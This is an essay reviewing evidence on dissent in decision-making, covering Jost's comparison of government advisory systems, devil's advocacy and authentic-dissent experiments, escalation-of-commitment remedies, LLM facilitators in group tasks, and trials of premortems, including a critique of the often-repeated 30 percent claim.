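George and Destler argued mainly from the experience of a few American presidents. The political scientist Tyler Jost has since compared governments around the world. In *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), he calculates that states have fallen short of their goals in over half of the international crises they started since the Second World War. He asks whether some of those states failed because of how information reached their leaders.

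Jost sorts governments by how easily leaders can get information from their diplomats, defence officials and intelligence services, and by whether those officials can see and check one another's information. In an "integrated" system they can do both. In a "siloed" system each service reports to the leader but can't check the others. In a "fragmented" system the leader decides largely without them. (A fourth type, "dictatorial", is rare.)

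Pakistan's government in the 1990s was siloed. Its prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, had a committee where he could hear from each service, but the services shared little below that level. In 1999 he approved an incursion into Indian-held territory at Kargil, believing that other countries would not react strongly, though Pakistan's diplomats knew they would. Jost classes Johnson's government as unusually fragmented for a stable democracy. Several war games had forecast that bombing would not make North Vietnam give up, but Johnson's system did not convey such information to him effectively.

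The data cover 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. States with integrated systems were significantly less likely than those with siloed or fragmented ones to start crises in which they missed their main objectives. In *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, Mastro (2025) argues that the book's biggest statistical contribution is its finding that the design of these institutions is a better predictor of how states do in crises than whether they are democracies.

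This is better evidence than any single story about Ball or Blair, but it doesn't prove that a better advisory system prevents bad wars. Leaders choose their systems, and Jost finds that they tend to avoid integrated ones when they think their officials could harm them politically. A leader who fears officials may have other problems that lead to failure abroad, such as an army organised to prevent coups instead of to fight. Nearly two in five leaders since 1946 switched from one type of system to another, so a leader's fixed personality can't explain everything. But the switches often came when politics changed too. Mao Zedong's China had an integrated system in 1962, when it handled a crisis well, and a fragmented one in 1969, when it misjudged a border conflict with the Soviet Union. Between those dates the Cultural Revolution had thrown the Chinese state into turmoil, which could have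 damaged its judgment in many ways.

A leader can also miss an objective without having miscalculated. If Obama was right to launch the raid at odds of 55 percent, he would still have been right if the house had been empty, though the raid would have counted as a failure in a tally of outcomes. Over thousands of decisions, such bad luck should affect each type of system about equally, but leaders who take bigger gambles for good reasons would look worse than they are.

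Mastro instead questions the case studies' assumption that officials had good information that failed to reach the leader. Officials are often uncertain themselves, Mastro argues, and leaders can dismiss accurate advice that conflicts with their beliefs. Vietnam partly supports both views. The specialists' knowledge and the war games' forecasts had trouble reaching Johnson, as Jost would expect, but Ball's memorandum of July 1965 did reach him and he sent the troops anyway.

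The findings fit George's proposal better than they fit a devil's advocate office, because they concern departments with their own information and views. Jost makes the proposal more specific by arguing that leaders need to hear from at least diplomats and defence officials, since diplomats know more about what an adversary might accept and defence officials know more about what force can achieve. But well-informed officials can embarrass a leader as well as correct one, so the leaders with most to fear from their own governments have a reason to keep officials uninformed. Mastro thinks President Donald Trump's treatment of the federal bureaucracy follows this pattern.

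## Assigned dissent and real dissent: the experiments

Leaders choose their own advisers, so it's hard to tell from history whether critics improve decisions or whether leaders who tolerate critics would have decided well anyway. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which groups get a critic. Psychologists and management scholars have run such experiments since the 1970s, mostly on invented problems and often with students.

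### How a typical experiment works

Participants read about a company that faces a decision, such as whether to build a factory abroad. Some receive an expert's report recommending a plan. Others receive the same report with a devil's advocate's critique, which attacks the plan's assumptions without offering another plan. In a variant called dialectical inquiry, the report comes with a complete counter-plan that starts from opposite assumptions. The participants then write a recommendation. Researchers count the alternatives the participants considered, and judges rate the quality of the recommendations.

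If President Johnson's advisers had used devil's advocacy in 1964, someone would have attacked their six-week forecast for the bombing of North Vietnam. Dialectical inquiry would have required someone to assume that bombing would fail and to draw up a full plan for a negotiated way out.

In 1990 the management scholar Charles Schwenk statistically combined the results of these experiments in a meta-analysis. People who had a devil's advocate did better than people who heard only the expert. That is a weak comparison, though, because almost anything that makes people read a report more critically might do the same. Neither devil's advocacy nor dialectical inquiry clearly beat the other.

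A later experiment favoured the devil's advocate more strongly. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, gave groups a case problem, either face to face or through computers. Groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose better recommendations than groups that used dialectical inquiry or heard only an expert. Dialectical inquiry presents a full counter-plan, which may lead a group to pick one of the two plans, while a critique leaves it to look for something better. Groups working through computers also considered more alternatives than those meeting in person, but needed more rounds of voting to agree.

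Scholars of intelligence have drawn on this work because American law requires agencies to use alternative analysis. In *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a doctoral dissertation, Stephen Coulthart reviewed a random sample of the research on twelve structured techniques. He found moderate to strong evidence for three of them, including devil's advocacy, and concluded that conflict tends to improve analysis. His own experiment, with 21 graduate students, did not test that conclusion. Another of the three was listing and testing competing hypotheses, which several later experiments failed to support. The evidence for devil's advocacy has held up better, but it comes largely from business cases. In Coulthart's survey of 80 analysts at one American agency, one in three said they never used structured techniques.

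Many of the older experiments gave participants the critique in writing, so they didn't have to consider whether its author believed it. But in a meeting, people usually know when a colleague has been told to disagree with them.

### When the critic doesn't mean it

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared groups facing a devil's advocate with groups facing someone who really disagreed, and with groups that had no dissenter. The abstract of their study, reproduced in *Is “Devil’s Advocate” a bad way to improve decision making?*, reports that real dissent led people to have more original thoughts, consider the opposite position more and change their attitudes more. The devil's advocate led people to think of more reasons for what they already believed, an unintended effect that the researchers call cognitive bolstering.

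If a general knows that an officer is only pretending to doubt the invasion plan, he may treat the objections as practice for defending the plan in public. The challenge procedure would then give him better answers and more confidence in the plan, even though it is no more likely to succeed.

One possible explanation is that people argue badly for things they don't believe. Another is that audiences discount even good arguments from someone who is playing a part. The remedies would differ, since practice might improve a weak advocate but wouldn't stop the audience from discounting the argument.

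In the earlier study, people had not known what the devil's advocate really thought. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it. A real dissenter without the role did better than all three on the number and quality of solutions people produced.

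In the most interesting case, the devil's advocate actually held the assigned view and everyone knew it, yet still did less good than a dissenter with no official role. So the role itself seems to have weakened the challenge, as it may have weakened George Ball's over Vietnam.

Nemeth explained the difference between real and assigned dissent in an interview with Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. She thinks the jolt of finding that someone really believes something else makes people reconsider more than the information in the argument does. People also can't argue properly with someone who is pretending. But her experiments mostly measured what people thought and the ideas they came up with, so we can't tell from them how often a real dissenter stops a group from making a bad decision.

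In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Stefan Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues studied what groups do next. They recruited more experienced participants, 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations. They asked each person which option they preferred, then formed groups of three. In some groups all three favoured the same option, and in others one person disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate.

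The researchers tested whether groups would look mainly for information that supported the option they already preferred. Real disagreement prevented this better than a devil's advocate did. Confidence played an important role, presumably because people who are less sure of themselves have more reason to read the other side's evidence. This finding is unusually useful for understanding how an objection affects a decision, since it connects disagreement to confidence and confidence to what people do.

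The easiest way to test whether the group then decides better is a "hidden profile" task, in which each member has some facts that the others lack and the right answer becomes clear only when they combine them. Groups are surprisingly bad at these tasks. They spend their time on facts everyone already has, and members tend to trust information that fits their first choice.

Klocke (2007), in *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, used such a task to compare real disagreement with training. The training explained one of these biases and let people experience it in an exercise. Trained groups discussed more information and favoured their initial preferences less, but they did not make better decisions. Groups whose members disagreed at the start made better decisions, but only if they had received no training.

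Disagreement improved how people privately judged the facts they heard, but it did not make the discussions fairer. People in divided groups were more inclined to bring up facts that favoured their own side. Better decisions were associated with better private judgment rather than with what people said aloud. A chairman who wants a calm, balanced meeting may therefore have the wrong goal, and minutes showing a thorough discussion are poor evidence that anyone reconsidered.

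Klocke cites an earlier experiment in which disagreement improved decisions even when no member had started out preferring the right answer. Nemeth similarly says that although the majority on a jury's first ballot predicts the verdict almost 90 percent of the time, a single dissenter makes it easier for others to think for themselves, even if the dissenter is wrong. This gives some support to the veterans of Israel's Revision Department who said that nobody should judge it only by counting its correct predictions. The support is stronger for the times when its officers really disagreed with Aman than for the papers in which they argued a case because their job required it.

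The obvious advice is to include people who really disagree, roughly as Alexander George proposed for American presidents, but they are hard to find. Nemeth points out that presidents choose cabinet members who think like them and will be loyal, so a cabinet that looks varied may contain very little difference of opinion. If everyone agrees, the leader can bring in an outsider who disagrees or settle for a substitute for real dissent.

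The substitute Nemeth likes best comes from an investment firm, Finchwood Capital. After its staff decide to buy a stock, they spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, and then answer questions about it. Nemeth thinks this is about as close to real dissent as a group that agrees can get. Like a premortem, the method makes people argue against their own conclusion instead of listening to someone else do it. Her evidence for it is one firm's practice. A government that has already announced a war will find such a memo harder to act on than a firm that can sell the stock.

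### Getting people to stop

A separate set of experiments deals with escalation of commitment, where the problem is abandoning a plan, which is harder than choosing one. Pala, Vriens and Vennix ran a typical experiment in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*. They told business students to imagine that they sat on a supermarket chain's board and had strongly supported a discount strategy. The students wrote a paragraph defending the strategy and decided how much of a million euros to put into it. They then learned that the strategy was doing badly and decided again.

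Before the second decision, some students received a list of factors that affected the business, others received a diagram showing how such factors influenced one another, and the rest got no help.

| Help given | Average first investment | Average second investment |
|---|---|---|
| None | €774,000 | €624,000 |
| List of factors | €747,000 | €489,000 |
| Diagram | €760,000 | €433,000 |

The diagram worked better than no help. The evidence that the list helped was weaker, but the difference between the list and the diagram could easily have been chance. Even the students without help cut their investment by about a fifth, so they had not ignored the bad news. Experiments like this usually find that people withdraw too little, which is less dramatic than investing more and more but can still ruin a company.

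Critics seem to have only a modest effect on escalation of commitment. Pala and colleagues report that Schwenk's 1988 test of whether a devil's advocate reduces it found only marginal support. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, combined a devil's advocate with real disagreement. They asked people how they would divide money between two alternatives, and put them into groups of three who either agreed or disagreed. In some groups of each kind, one member played devil's advocate. Over a series of decisions, escalation fell in groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate.

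That result makes the procedure look better than Nemeth's experiments do. Perhaps the role gives a real minority more time to speak, or makes it less awkward for them to keep objecting after losing the first vote. If so, it is useful mainly where real dissenters already exist, and a government whose officials all support a war would gain little from appointing one of them to argue against it.

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, left critics out and changed the conditions under which people decided. They compared six techniques:

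| What they did | Among the three most effective? |
|---|---|
| Had people set minimum targets and agree to change policy if they missed them | Yes |
| Made a bad outcome less threatening to the decision-maker | Yes |
| Told people they would be judged on how well they made the decision | Yes |
| Told people they would be judged on how their first investment turned out | No |
| Had people list the advantages and disadvantages of each option | No |
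| Told people that their decisions were a good sign of their ability | No |

Listing advantages and disadvantages was not among the techniques that worked, though most people would recommend it to someone who might be making a mistake. A person who wants to continue can presumably think of advantages easily.

According to Pala and colleagues, judging people by results increased their commitment instead of reducing it, apparently because they kept going in the hope of proving that they had been right. This is a problem for democracies, where voters judge leaders mainly by results. It may also explain why critics have such a small effect. Arguing that a war is failing also implies that the president was wrong to start it, so a critic can make it harder for the president to stop. A tactful critic would try to separate the two claims, for instance by arguing that the decision was reasonable last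 year but the facts have since changed.

A minimum target is a simple stopping condition, which Johnson's advisers lacked when the bombing of North Vietnam began. Such a rule is useful because decision makers promise to change course if they miss the target. Governments often set targets, but they less often say what they will give up if they miss them.

*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* reports experiments by William Boulding and colleagues in which senior executives decided whether to drop a failing new product. The executives had a strong bias towards continuing. Neither better information nor a stopping rule they had set themselves at the launch reduced it much. The most effective measures were a stopping rule set for them in advance and a new person to make the decision. Bringing in a new person worked marginally better, but neither measure removed the bias completely.

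This partly contradicts Simonson and Staw, whose participants set their own targets and benefited from them. The difference may come from the people or the tasks. A leader who can choose should probably assume the less favorable result and let someone else set the threshold, because people who expect to succeed have little reason to choose a demanding one and know they can change it.

Handing the decision to someone new has the broadest support. *An empirical test of Staw and Ross prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, 1989) found that this helped under some conditions in a working organisation. Banks also let go of bad loans more readily after their executives change. The 1989 test found no benefit from making failure less risky, so Simonson and Staw's second technique has weaker support. A country can't change presidents every time a war goes badly, but it can have people who did not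 approve the war review it. Those reviewers will still report to someone who approved it.

Not every experiment finds the escalation that these remedies address. *Escalation Bias* describes seven comparisons, with 365 participants, of decisions about advertising and product design. There was little sign that people preferred to reinvest in projects that were doing badly, as they should have if they were prone to escalation. The tendency is common enough to plan for, but a critic who assumes that every persistent leader is escalating will sometimes talk one out of a good policy that was about to work.

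### Language models as devil's advocates

Researchers have recently given the devil's advocate's job to language models, partly because a model has no career to protect. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes another attraction, which is that human devil's advocates often argue superficially for views they don't hold. The paper also describes an earlier experiment by Chiang and colleagues, in which a model challenged groups predicting risks and improved their decisions under some conditions. Nemeth's results suggest a reason to doubt this approach, since everyone knows the model has been told to disagree.

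The largest of the recent experiments, reported in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), had a good result. It gave 138 groups of three strangers a hidden-profile task in which they chose the best of three job candidates in an online chat. Each member saw six ratings for each candidate, four that everyone could see and two that only that member could see. The best candidate had the most "exceptional" ratings overall, but the ratings each member saw pointed to a different candidate.

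In two thirds of the groups, a language model followed the conversation without access to the ratings. After each message someone posted, it scored from 0 to 100 how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate. It took the highest-scoring action if the score was above 70. Its score for devil's advocacy rose when people agreed quickly without considering alternatives, so it did not object to everything the way a bad human devil's advocate might.

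Fifteen of the 46 groups without the model (33 percent) unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 52 of the 92 groups with it (57 percent). Whether the model wrote to the whole group or privately to each member made no difference to accuracy.

This is a large improvement, but nobody can tell how much of it came from the devil's advocate, because nearly everyone also received summaries and many received prompts to speak. A group counted as right only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and the groups with a model were much more likely to vote unanimously for any candidate. The model may therefore have helped partly by getting people to agree, although a devil's advocate is supposed to challenge agreement. That effect would be unwelcome in a cabinet that had settled on the wrong policy.

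Groups of strangers choosing a job candidate also have no boss. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that added a hierarchy. Each of the 12 groups had three "seniors" and a "junior", and the seniors could decide whether the junior received a bonus. The researchers gave the seniors reasons to prefer a safe choice and the junior reasons to prefer a bold one. After about every eight messages, a language model posted an argument against the leading view.

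The juniors liked it. Their satisfaction with the outcome rose from 4.08 to 4.96 on a seven-point scale. Their sense that they could safely disagree did not change significantly. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, reported on 24 groups, and this paper also covers what the groups decided. The final choice matched the seniors' preference about 80 percent of the time, and the model's arguments left decisions largely unchanged. (The two papers appear to share 12 groups, because the juniors' scores for safety with the AI advocate are identical, so they are not independent evidence.)

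The participants felt better about a decision that had not changed, much as Ball and his colleagues did. An organisation that judged this devil's advocate by a staff survey would rate it a success.

In the other 12 groups, the junior could also disagree anonymously by sending the model a private message, which the model reworded and posted as its own opinion. Juniors felt less safe in these groups, where their sense of safety averaged 3.17, compared with 4.25 when no AI took part. Some seniors ignored the model, and one explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The juniors then saw the group dismiss their own arguments. One of the main strengths of real dissent is that somebody visibly holds the opinion, and passing it through an official critic removed that strength.

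AI disagreement can still affect confidence. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people predicted things such as a stranger's income, then saw advice from a panel of AI systems. In one set of comparisons, a unanimous panel raised their confidence by an average of 0.40 to 0.51 points, depending on the task, while a divided panel lowered it by 0.21 to 0.23. Agreement thus changed confidence about twice as much as disagreement did. A minister who consults several similar models that agree could easily become too confident, since models with the same training may share the same mistakes.

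### From the laboratory to the cabinet room

Seniority does not seem to prevent the errors found in these experiments. Schulz-Hardt's participants were employees and managers, and Boulding's were senior executives with a strong bias towards continuing. The most common complaint about the experiments, that results from students may not apply to ministers, is fair but not the most serious one.

The stakes are a bigger difference. A student who gives up on an imaginary supermarket loses nothing, while a president who gives up on a war may lose an election and has to explain the deaths. So the experiments probably understate how hard it is to make a leader stop. They also probably overstate how much attention a critic gets, because the researcher makes sure everyone receives the critique, whereas Ball's first long memorandum took months to reach Johnson.

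How well a result carries over also depends on what went wrong. The hidden-profile experiments are quite a good model of Israel in September 2023, when V and the head of the Revision Department each had part of the warning. Real disagreement seems to make groups better at putting such parts together. On Vietnam, Johnson had read Ball's case and rejected it, so the experiments on stopping rules and on who reviews a failing policy are more relevant. For a question like the Soviet Union's ultimate aims, there may be no decisive fact for anyone to contribute, and Córdova and colleagues say they don't know whether their method would help in such cases.

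None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what happens when the same person plays devil's advocate many times, which is a constant concern in real offices. A group new to the practice may find it stimulating at first and tiresome by the second month, or it may slowly get used to hearing objections and begin to raise its own. The Israeli and American histories contain hints of both.

Intelligence agencies could test dissent in their ordinary work. An agency that makes hundreds of forecasts a year could assign a devil's advocate to a random half of them, ask the analysts for a probability before and after the challenge, and score both against what happened. It could also add a real dissenter to some of the groups to see whether that improved the forecasts more. Wars are too rare for this method, but ministers also approve many smaller operations and projects. A government could randomly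 assign reviewers to those and record how often a plan was changed or dropped.

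## Premortems: the procedure and its trials

Colleagues can easily discount a devil's advocate because they know that objecting is that person's job. In a premortem, everyone has that job for an hour or two, including the people who wrote the plan.

Gary Klein demonstrated people's reluctance to question a plan, the problem premortems are meant to solve, while teaching a class on the method at a 2022 conference. He gave the participants time to read the agenda, which listed some events in an odd order, and asked for questions or comments. Nobody spoke. McDermott (2023), who was there, had noticed the oddities but explained them away. People will probably find it much harder to question a general's plan than a workshop agenda.

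### The procedure

Klein describes a typical session in five steps:

1. Someone briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes everyone writes down, alone, every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally think it impolitic to mention.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they keep going round until they have recorded them all.
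5. Afterwards the project manager looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

In one of Klein's examples, an executive suggested that a billion-dollar environmental project had "failed" because interest waned when the chief executive retired, a risk few people would raise in an ordinary planning meeting.

Contractors that run nuclear sites for the US Department of Energy have a guide, EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, in which the facilitator describes the failure vividly, with lawsuits, dismissals and former teammates who avoid each other's eyes in the street. Nobody may talk during the writing, which can last 20 minutes, because otherwise the most vocal people tend to dominate. The guide also suggests inviting a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project.

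Assuming failure probably helps partly for social reasons. Someone who says a plan might fail is disagreeing with whoever wrote it. Once the leader has declared the plan a failure, explaining why it failed no longer means disagreeing with anyone, and people who can do so look clever. McDermott remembers feeling pressure to say something insightful at an earlier premortem, about two decades before the class. In a session on software for planning air campaigns, a man who had been silent through a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

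Assuming that the plan has failed may also make failure easier to think about. Friedman's survey suggested a habit of imagining more easily how a claim could be true than how it could be false. This habit normally favours the claim that a plan will work. In a premortem, planners have to explain why the plan failed, so the same habit leads them to look for weaknesses.

### An example: a limited strike

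Suppose a government plans to bomb a warehouse where a militia keeps the drones it fires at merchant ships. The raid will take one night, and the planners think it will very likely stop the attacks. A facilitator asks five of them to imagine that three months have passed and the strike was a disaster. They spend ten minutes writing down reasons for the failure, then read them out and discuss what to change.

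| Who wrote it | Why the strike failed | Change to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analyst | The militia had moved the drones two days earlier | Photograph the site that afternoon, and cancel the raid if the drones have gone |
| Air force planner | A bomb hit the flats next door | Use smaller bombs and approach from the other side |
| Diplomat | A neighbouring country closed its airspace to us in protest | Consult its government first |
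| Naval officer | The militia hit a tanker the next morning, with no escort nearby | Move escort ships into place before the raid |
| Junior aide | The raid went perfectly, the attacks continued, and we kept bombing until we were at war | None yet |

The group can deal with the photographs, bombs, airspace and escorts in an afternoon. The aide's reason is harder to address, because if the militia can easily replace its drones, even a perfect strike will fail. The group could add a stopping condition, such as ruling out a second strike if attacks haven't halved within a month, or it could recommend not bombing at all. But Klein's last step gives the list to the project manager, who is looking for ways to strengthen the plan and may most easily overlook the aide's point, even though it is the most important one.

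Koller and Lovallo, who advocate premortems for business decisions, hold them after a company has decided to go ahead, and say they are not designed to change that decision. They think this timing changes people's incentives, presumably because nobody has to defend the project's existence. They also advise against having the chief executive or the project's champion run the session.

That may suit a company launching a product, but it is too late for a decision about war. Before the Bay of Pigs, officials' doubts changed the landing site but did not stop the invasion, and a premortem held after the decision could easily have the same result. *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure* describes a meeting just before the final commitment, when it is at least still possible to back out. The Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* recommends starting even earlier,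 because people facing a deadline tend to avoid hard truths. A government could hold the session before its leader has promised anything in public, and end it by asking everyone privately whether they would still go ahead.

Premortems can also cause trouble inside a government. *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* (Miller and Rosenblum, 2017) describes their use on American defence strategies. Miller learned the method from Paul Van Riper, the general whose forces sank the American fleet in the Millennium Challenge war game. He used it while leading an outside red team that reviewed Pentagon concepts and strategies from 2002 to 2007. He and Rosenblum write that the team used it in a couple of dozen reviews of concepts and learned something new every time.

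But they warn that a plan's opponents could tell the defence secretary that an hour's work had revealed a dozen major problems. News of the session could also leak, or participants could weaken the plan in a futile attempt to remove all risk. They therefore held premortems quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record.

Their worry about opponents is reasonable, because a good premortem will find a dozen problems in almost any plan, even one worth carrying out. But secrecy also has drawbacks. Without a record, nobody can check later which imagined failures happened or whether the planners made the changes they agreed to. A trusted group may also leave out the people with the most unwelcome information.

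### The 30 percent claim

Guides to premortems often repeat a figure of 30%. Klein wrote in 2007 that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington had found in 1989 that treating an outcome as if it had already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

Their experiments did not show this. *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, points out that they counted the reasons people gave but did not assess their quality. Someone who would otherwise have thought of ten reasons might think of thirteen, and all three extra reasons could be wrong.

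Mitchell, Russo and Pennington tested whether people explain past events differently from future ones. Past events are usually certain and future ones are not, so they separately varied whether people looked back at an event or forward to it, and whether the event was certain or only possible. People gave more reasons when the event was certain, while looking back instead of forward made little difference by itself. If this carries over to real plans, telling planners "This strike will fail; explain why" should work about as well as asking them to imagine that it has already failed. Asking why it *might* fail should work less well.

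Investors seem to find it hard to avoid misusing premortems. In 2019 Klein and two former investors, Paul Sonkin and Paul Johnson, wrote *Rendering a Powerful Tool Flaccid: The Misuse of Premortems on Wall Street*. *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis*, a Capital Allocators podcast episode with all three, presents the paper as a detailed look at how to use the method properly. Klein's original article shows how easily someone could misuse it. In a premortem, people assume the project has failed and explain what went wrong, whereas in an ordinary critique they consider what might go wrong. A firm that lists possible risks on a page of an investment memo and calls it a premortem is doing an ordinary critique.

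The warning is sensible, but supporters of the method could also use it to blame any disappointing result on misuse. The people running a trial should therefore write down the exact procedure beforehand.

The 30 percent figure began as a count of reasons, but it has changed as people have repeated it. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) drops the word "correctly" but keeps the rest. EFCOG's guide says the method improves the ability to identify risks "by up to 30%". In *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a 2026 paper on helping patients stop smoking, the claim has become a 30 percent gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes.

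### What the trials found

In the best-known direct trial, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) measured 178 university students' confidence in a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic. Some students held a premortem, in which they imagined that the plan had failed. Others listed pros and cons, listed only cons, or wrote a general critique, and a comparison group did none of these. *The premortem* reports that confidence fell most in the premortem group, about twice as much as in either group that made lists. The students then suggested solutions, and confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

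That recovery would be reasonable if the solutions were good. But nobody carried out the plan, so the trial can't show how much confidence the plan deserved at any stage. In the warehouse example, the planners might feel much better after solving four of the five problems, even though the unsolved one, raised by the aide, was the one that mattered.

Veinott's group at Michigan Technological University later tested whether any hard thinking about a plan would have the same effect. In *Premortem*, a 2020 poster, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott asked 53 students to rate a plan that gave people five days to change their email passwords after a possible security breach. The premortem group then imagined that the plan had failed completely, a second group imagined that it had succeeded, and a third did an unrelated task. Only the premortem group's change in confidence differed from that of the unrelated-task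 group. The effect was large by the usual standards of psychology, though the sample was small.

In a second experiment, 43 students held premortems either alone or in groups, and their confidence changed by similar amounts. The poster gives two statistics for this comparison that don't match, but neither would be significant. The sample was too small to rule out a real difference. Even if a minister's confidence falls just as much in a premortem held alone, the minister still needs the group to learn what the junior aide has noticed.

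Army cadets provided a better test, because they had to carry out their plans. In *Premortem light* (2016), 48 cadets at the same university (52 in a later account) worked in small teams on six unfamiliar field challenges. Each team used a short premortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking plans for the other half. With the premortem, the teams made better plans, got stuck on one idea less often and made fewer errors, and the course took no longer overall.

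This result is encouraging because the study measured what people did, while most other trials measured only what they thought. But the cadets knew when they were using the new method and may have tried harder. They also had to attempt every challenge, so the study shows that a premortem can improve how people carry out a plan, but it didn't test whether a premortem can lead them to abandon one.

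Two follow-up experiments compared the premortem with imagining a worst case. In one, 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, and the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons for failure and solutions, though of different kinds. In the other, 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, and the premortem produced more reasons for failure. Some of the benefit may therefore come from thinking seriously about failure, whatever the method.

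The strongest evidence that premortems produce correct objections comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, described in *The premortem*. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either premortems or brainstorming. The teams had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to give a torpedo a proximity fuse, which sets off the explosive near the target instead of on contact. The plan came from a real project that had run into problems its planners had not foreseen. A panel of senior academics judged the answers without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, suggested better changes, and more often identified the problems the real planners had missed.

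This result is much closer to what people think the 30 percent claim means. But the study used only one plan, with between 17 and 25 teams, and ordinary brainstorming is an easy method to beat. Keysor and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people who brainstorm in groups produce fewer distinct ideas than people who work separately. Premortems normally start with private writing, which could explain some of their advantage.

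Premortems produce long lists of risks. EFCOG reviewed 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina. They identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per session of about three hours. For projects that later completed a full list of risks, 313 of the 425 entries came from the premortem. EFCOG took this as a sign of effectiveness, but the premortem came first, so it got credit for every obvious risk. Only about a fifth of the risks it found were major, a similar share to the later reviews. EFCOG did not report how many of the risks happened.

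The largest trial is also the most discouraging. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 participants, who predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal, or solved anagrams. Some held a premortem and others imagined success (a "preparade"). Depending on the study, a third group either imagined the outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did nothing. Premortems lowered confidence, especially compared with preparades, but did not affect whether people acted to improve their results, for instance by doing research or changing a prediction.

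People who held premortems were also more likely to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. That is realistic for a basketball prediction, because the person making it can't influence the game. It is more worrying for a health goal, or when a military planner writes "bad weather" to avoid offending anyone. A facilitator could respond by asking how the team should have prepared for the bad weather.

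These participants worked alone on matters that affected mainly themselves. Nobody had to contradict a boss, so the studies don't test the benefit Klein cares about most. They are still good evidence that a premortem can lower people's confidence without changing what they do.

No controlled trial from 2022 to 2026 seems to have tested the method again, but researchers have used it as an established tool. In *Implementation Strategies Applied in Communities Matching Process (ISAC Match)*, a 2025 case study, five people imagined that it was a year later and a set of public health strategies had failed, and typed the reasons into a shared spreadsheet. The researchers used the answers to adapt their strategies and did not test whether they were right.

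### Lower confidence and better calibration

Several of these trials treat a fall in confidence as a success, but it is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with, as they often are. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, 96 percent of the national security officials would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer, so lowering confidence would probably help people like them.

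A premortem is unlikely to help underconfident people, such as the Canadian analysts whose forecasts Friedman cites. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue that agencies constantly warn analysts about overconfidence and almost never about underconfidence, so analysts may lower all their estimates without thinking harder. Participants in a premortem look only for reasons to expect failure, which could have the same effect.

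Even when planners are overconfident, lowering every estimate doesn't tell a leader which plans to reject. Suppose a government considers 100 limited strikes over many years. Half have sound plans and an 80 percent chance of success, and half have flawed plans and a 40 percent chance. The planners can't tell which are which, so they give every strike an 80 percent chance. The leader launches any strike whose estimated chance of success is above 50 percent. The table compares two premortems by Brier score, where lower is better.

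| | Estimate for sound plans | Estimate for flawed plans | Average Brier score | Strikes launched | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No premortem | 80% | 80% | 0.28 | 100 | 40 |
| Premortem that lowers every estimate | 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 100 | 40 |
| Premortem that exposes the flawed plans | 80% | 40% | 0.20 | 50 | 10 |

Both premortems lower confidence by an average of 20 points and leave the planners well calibrated. After the premortem that lowers every estimate, the planners give each of the 100 strikes a 60 percent chance of success, and 60 succeed. But the leader still launches all 100, so 40 fail. Only the premortem that exposes the flawed plans changes any decisions. If a trial reports only the average fall in confidence, readers can't tell which kind of premortem it tested.

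Now suppose the planners had been well calibrated from the start and given every strike a 60 percent chance. A premortem that took 20 points off every estimate would bring them down to 40 percent, and the leader would cancel all 100 strikes, including the 50 sound ones.

To test whether premortems improve decisions, researchers would need many plans, some sound and some flawed, whose results they knew and the participants didn't. They could use disguised historical projects, as Gallop and colleagues did with the torpedo. With live plans, nobody learns how a cancelled one would have turned out. Half of the groups would hold a premortem, and the other half would spend the same time privately writing down ordinary objections, to show whether assuming failure adds anything. Before and after the exercise, each group would estimate the plan's probability of success and decide whether to proceed.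 The main result would be whether the premortem groups rejected or repaired more of the flawed plans without also rejecting more of the sound ones.

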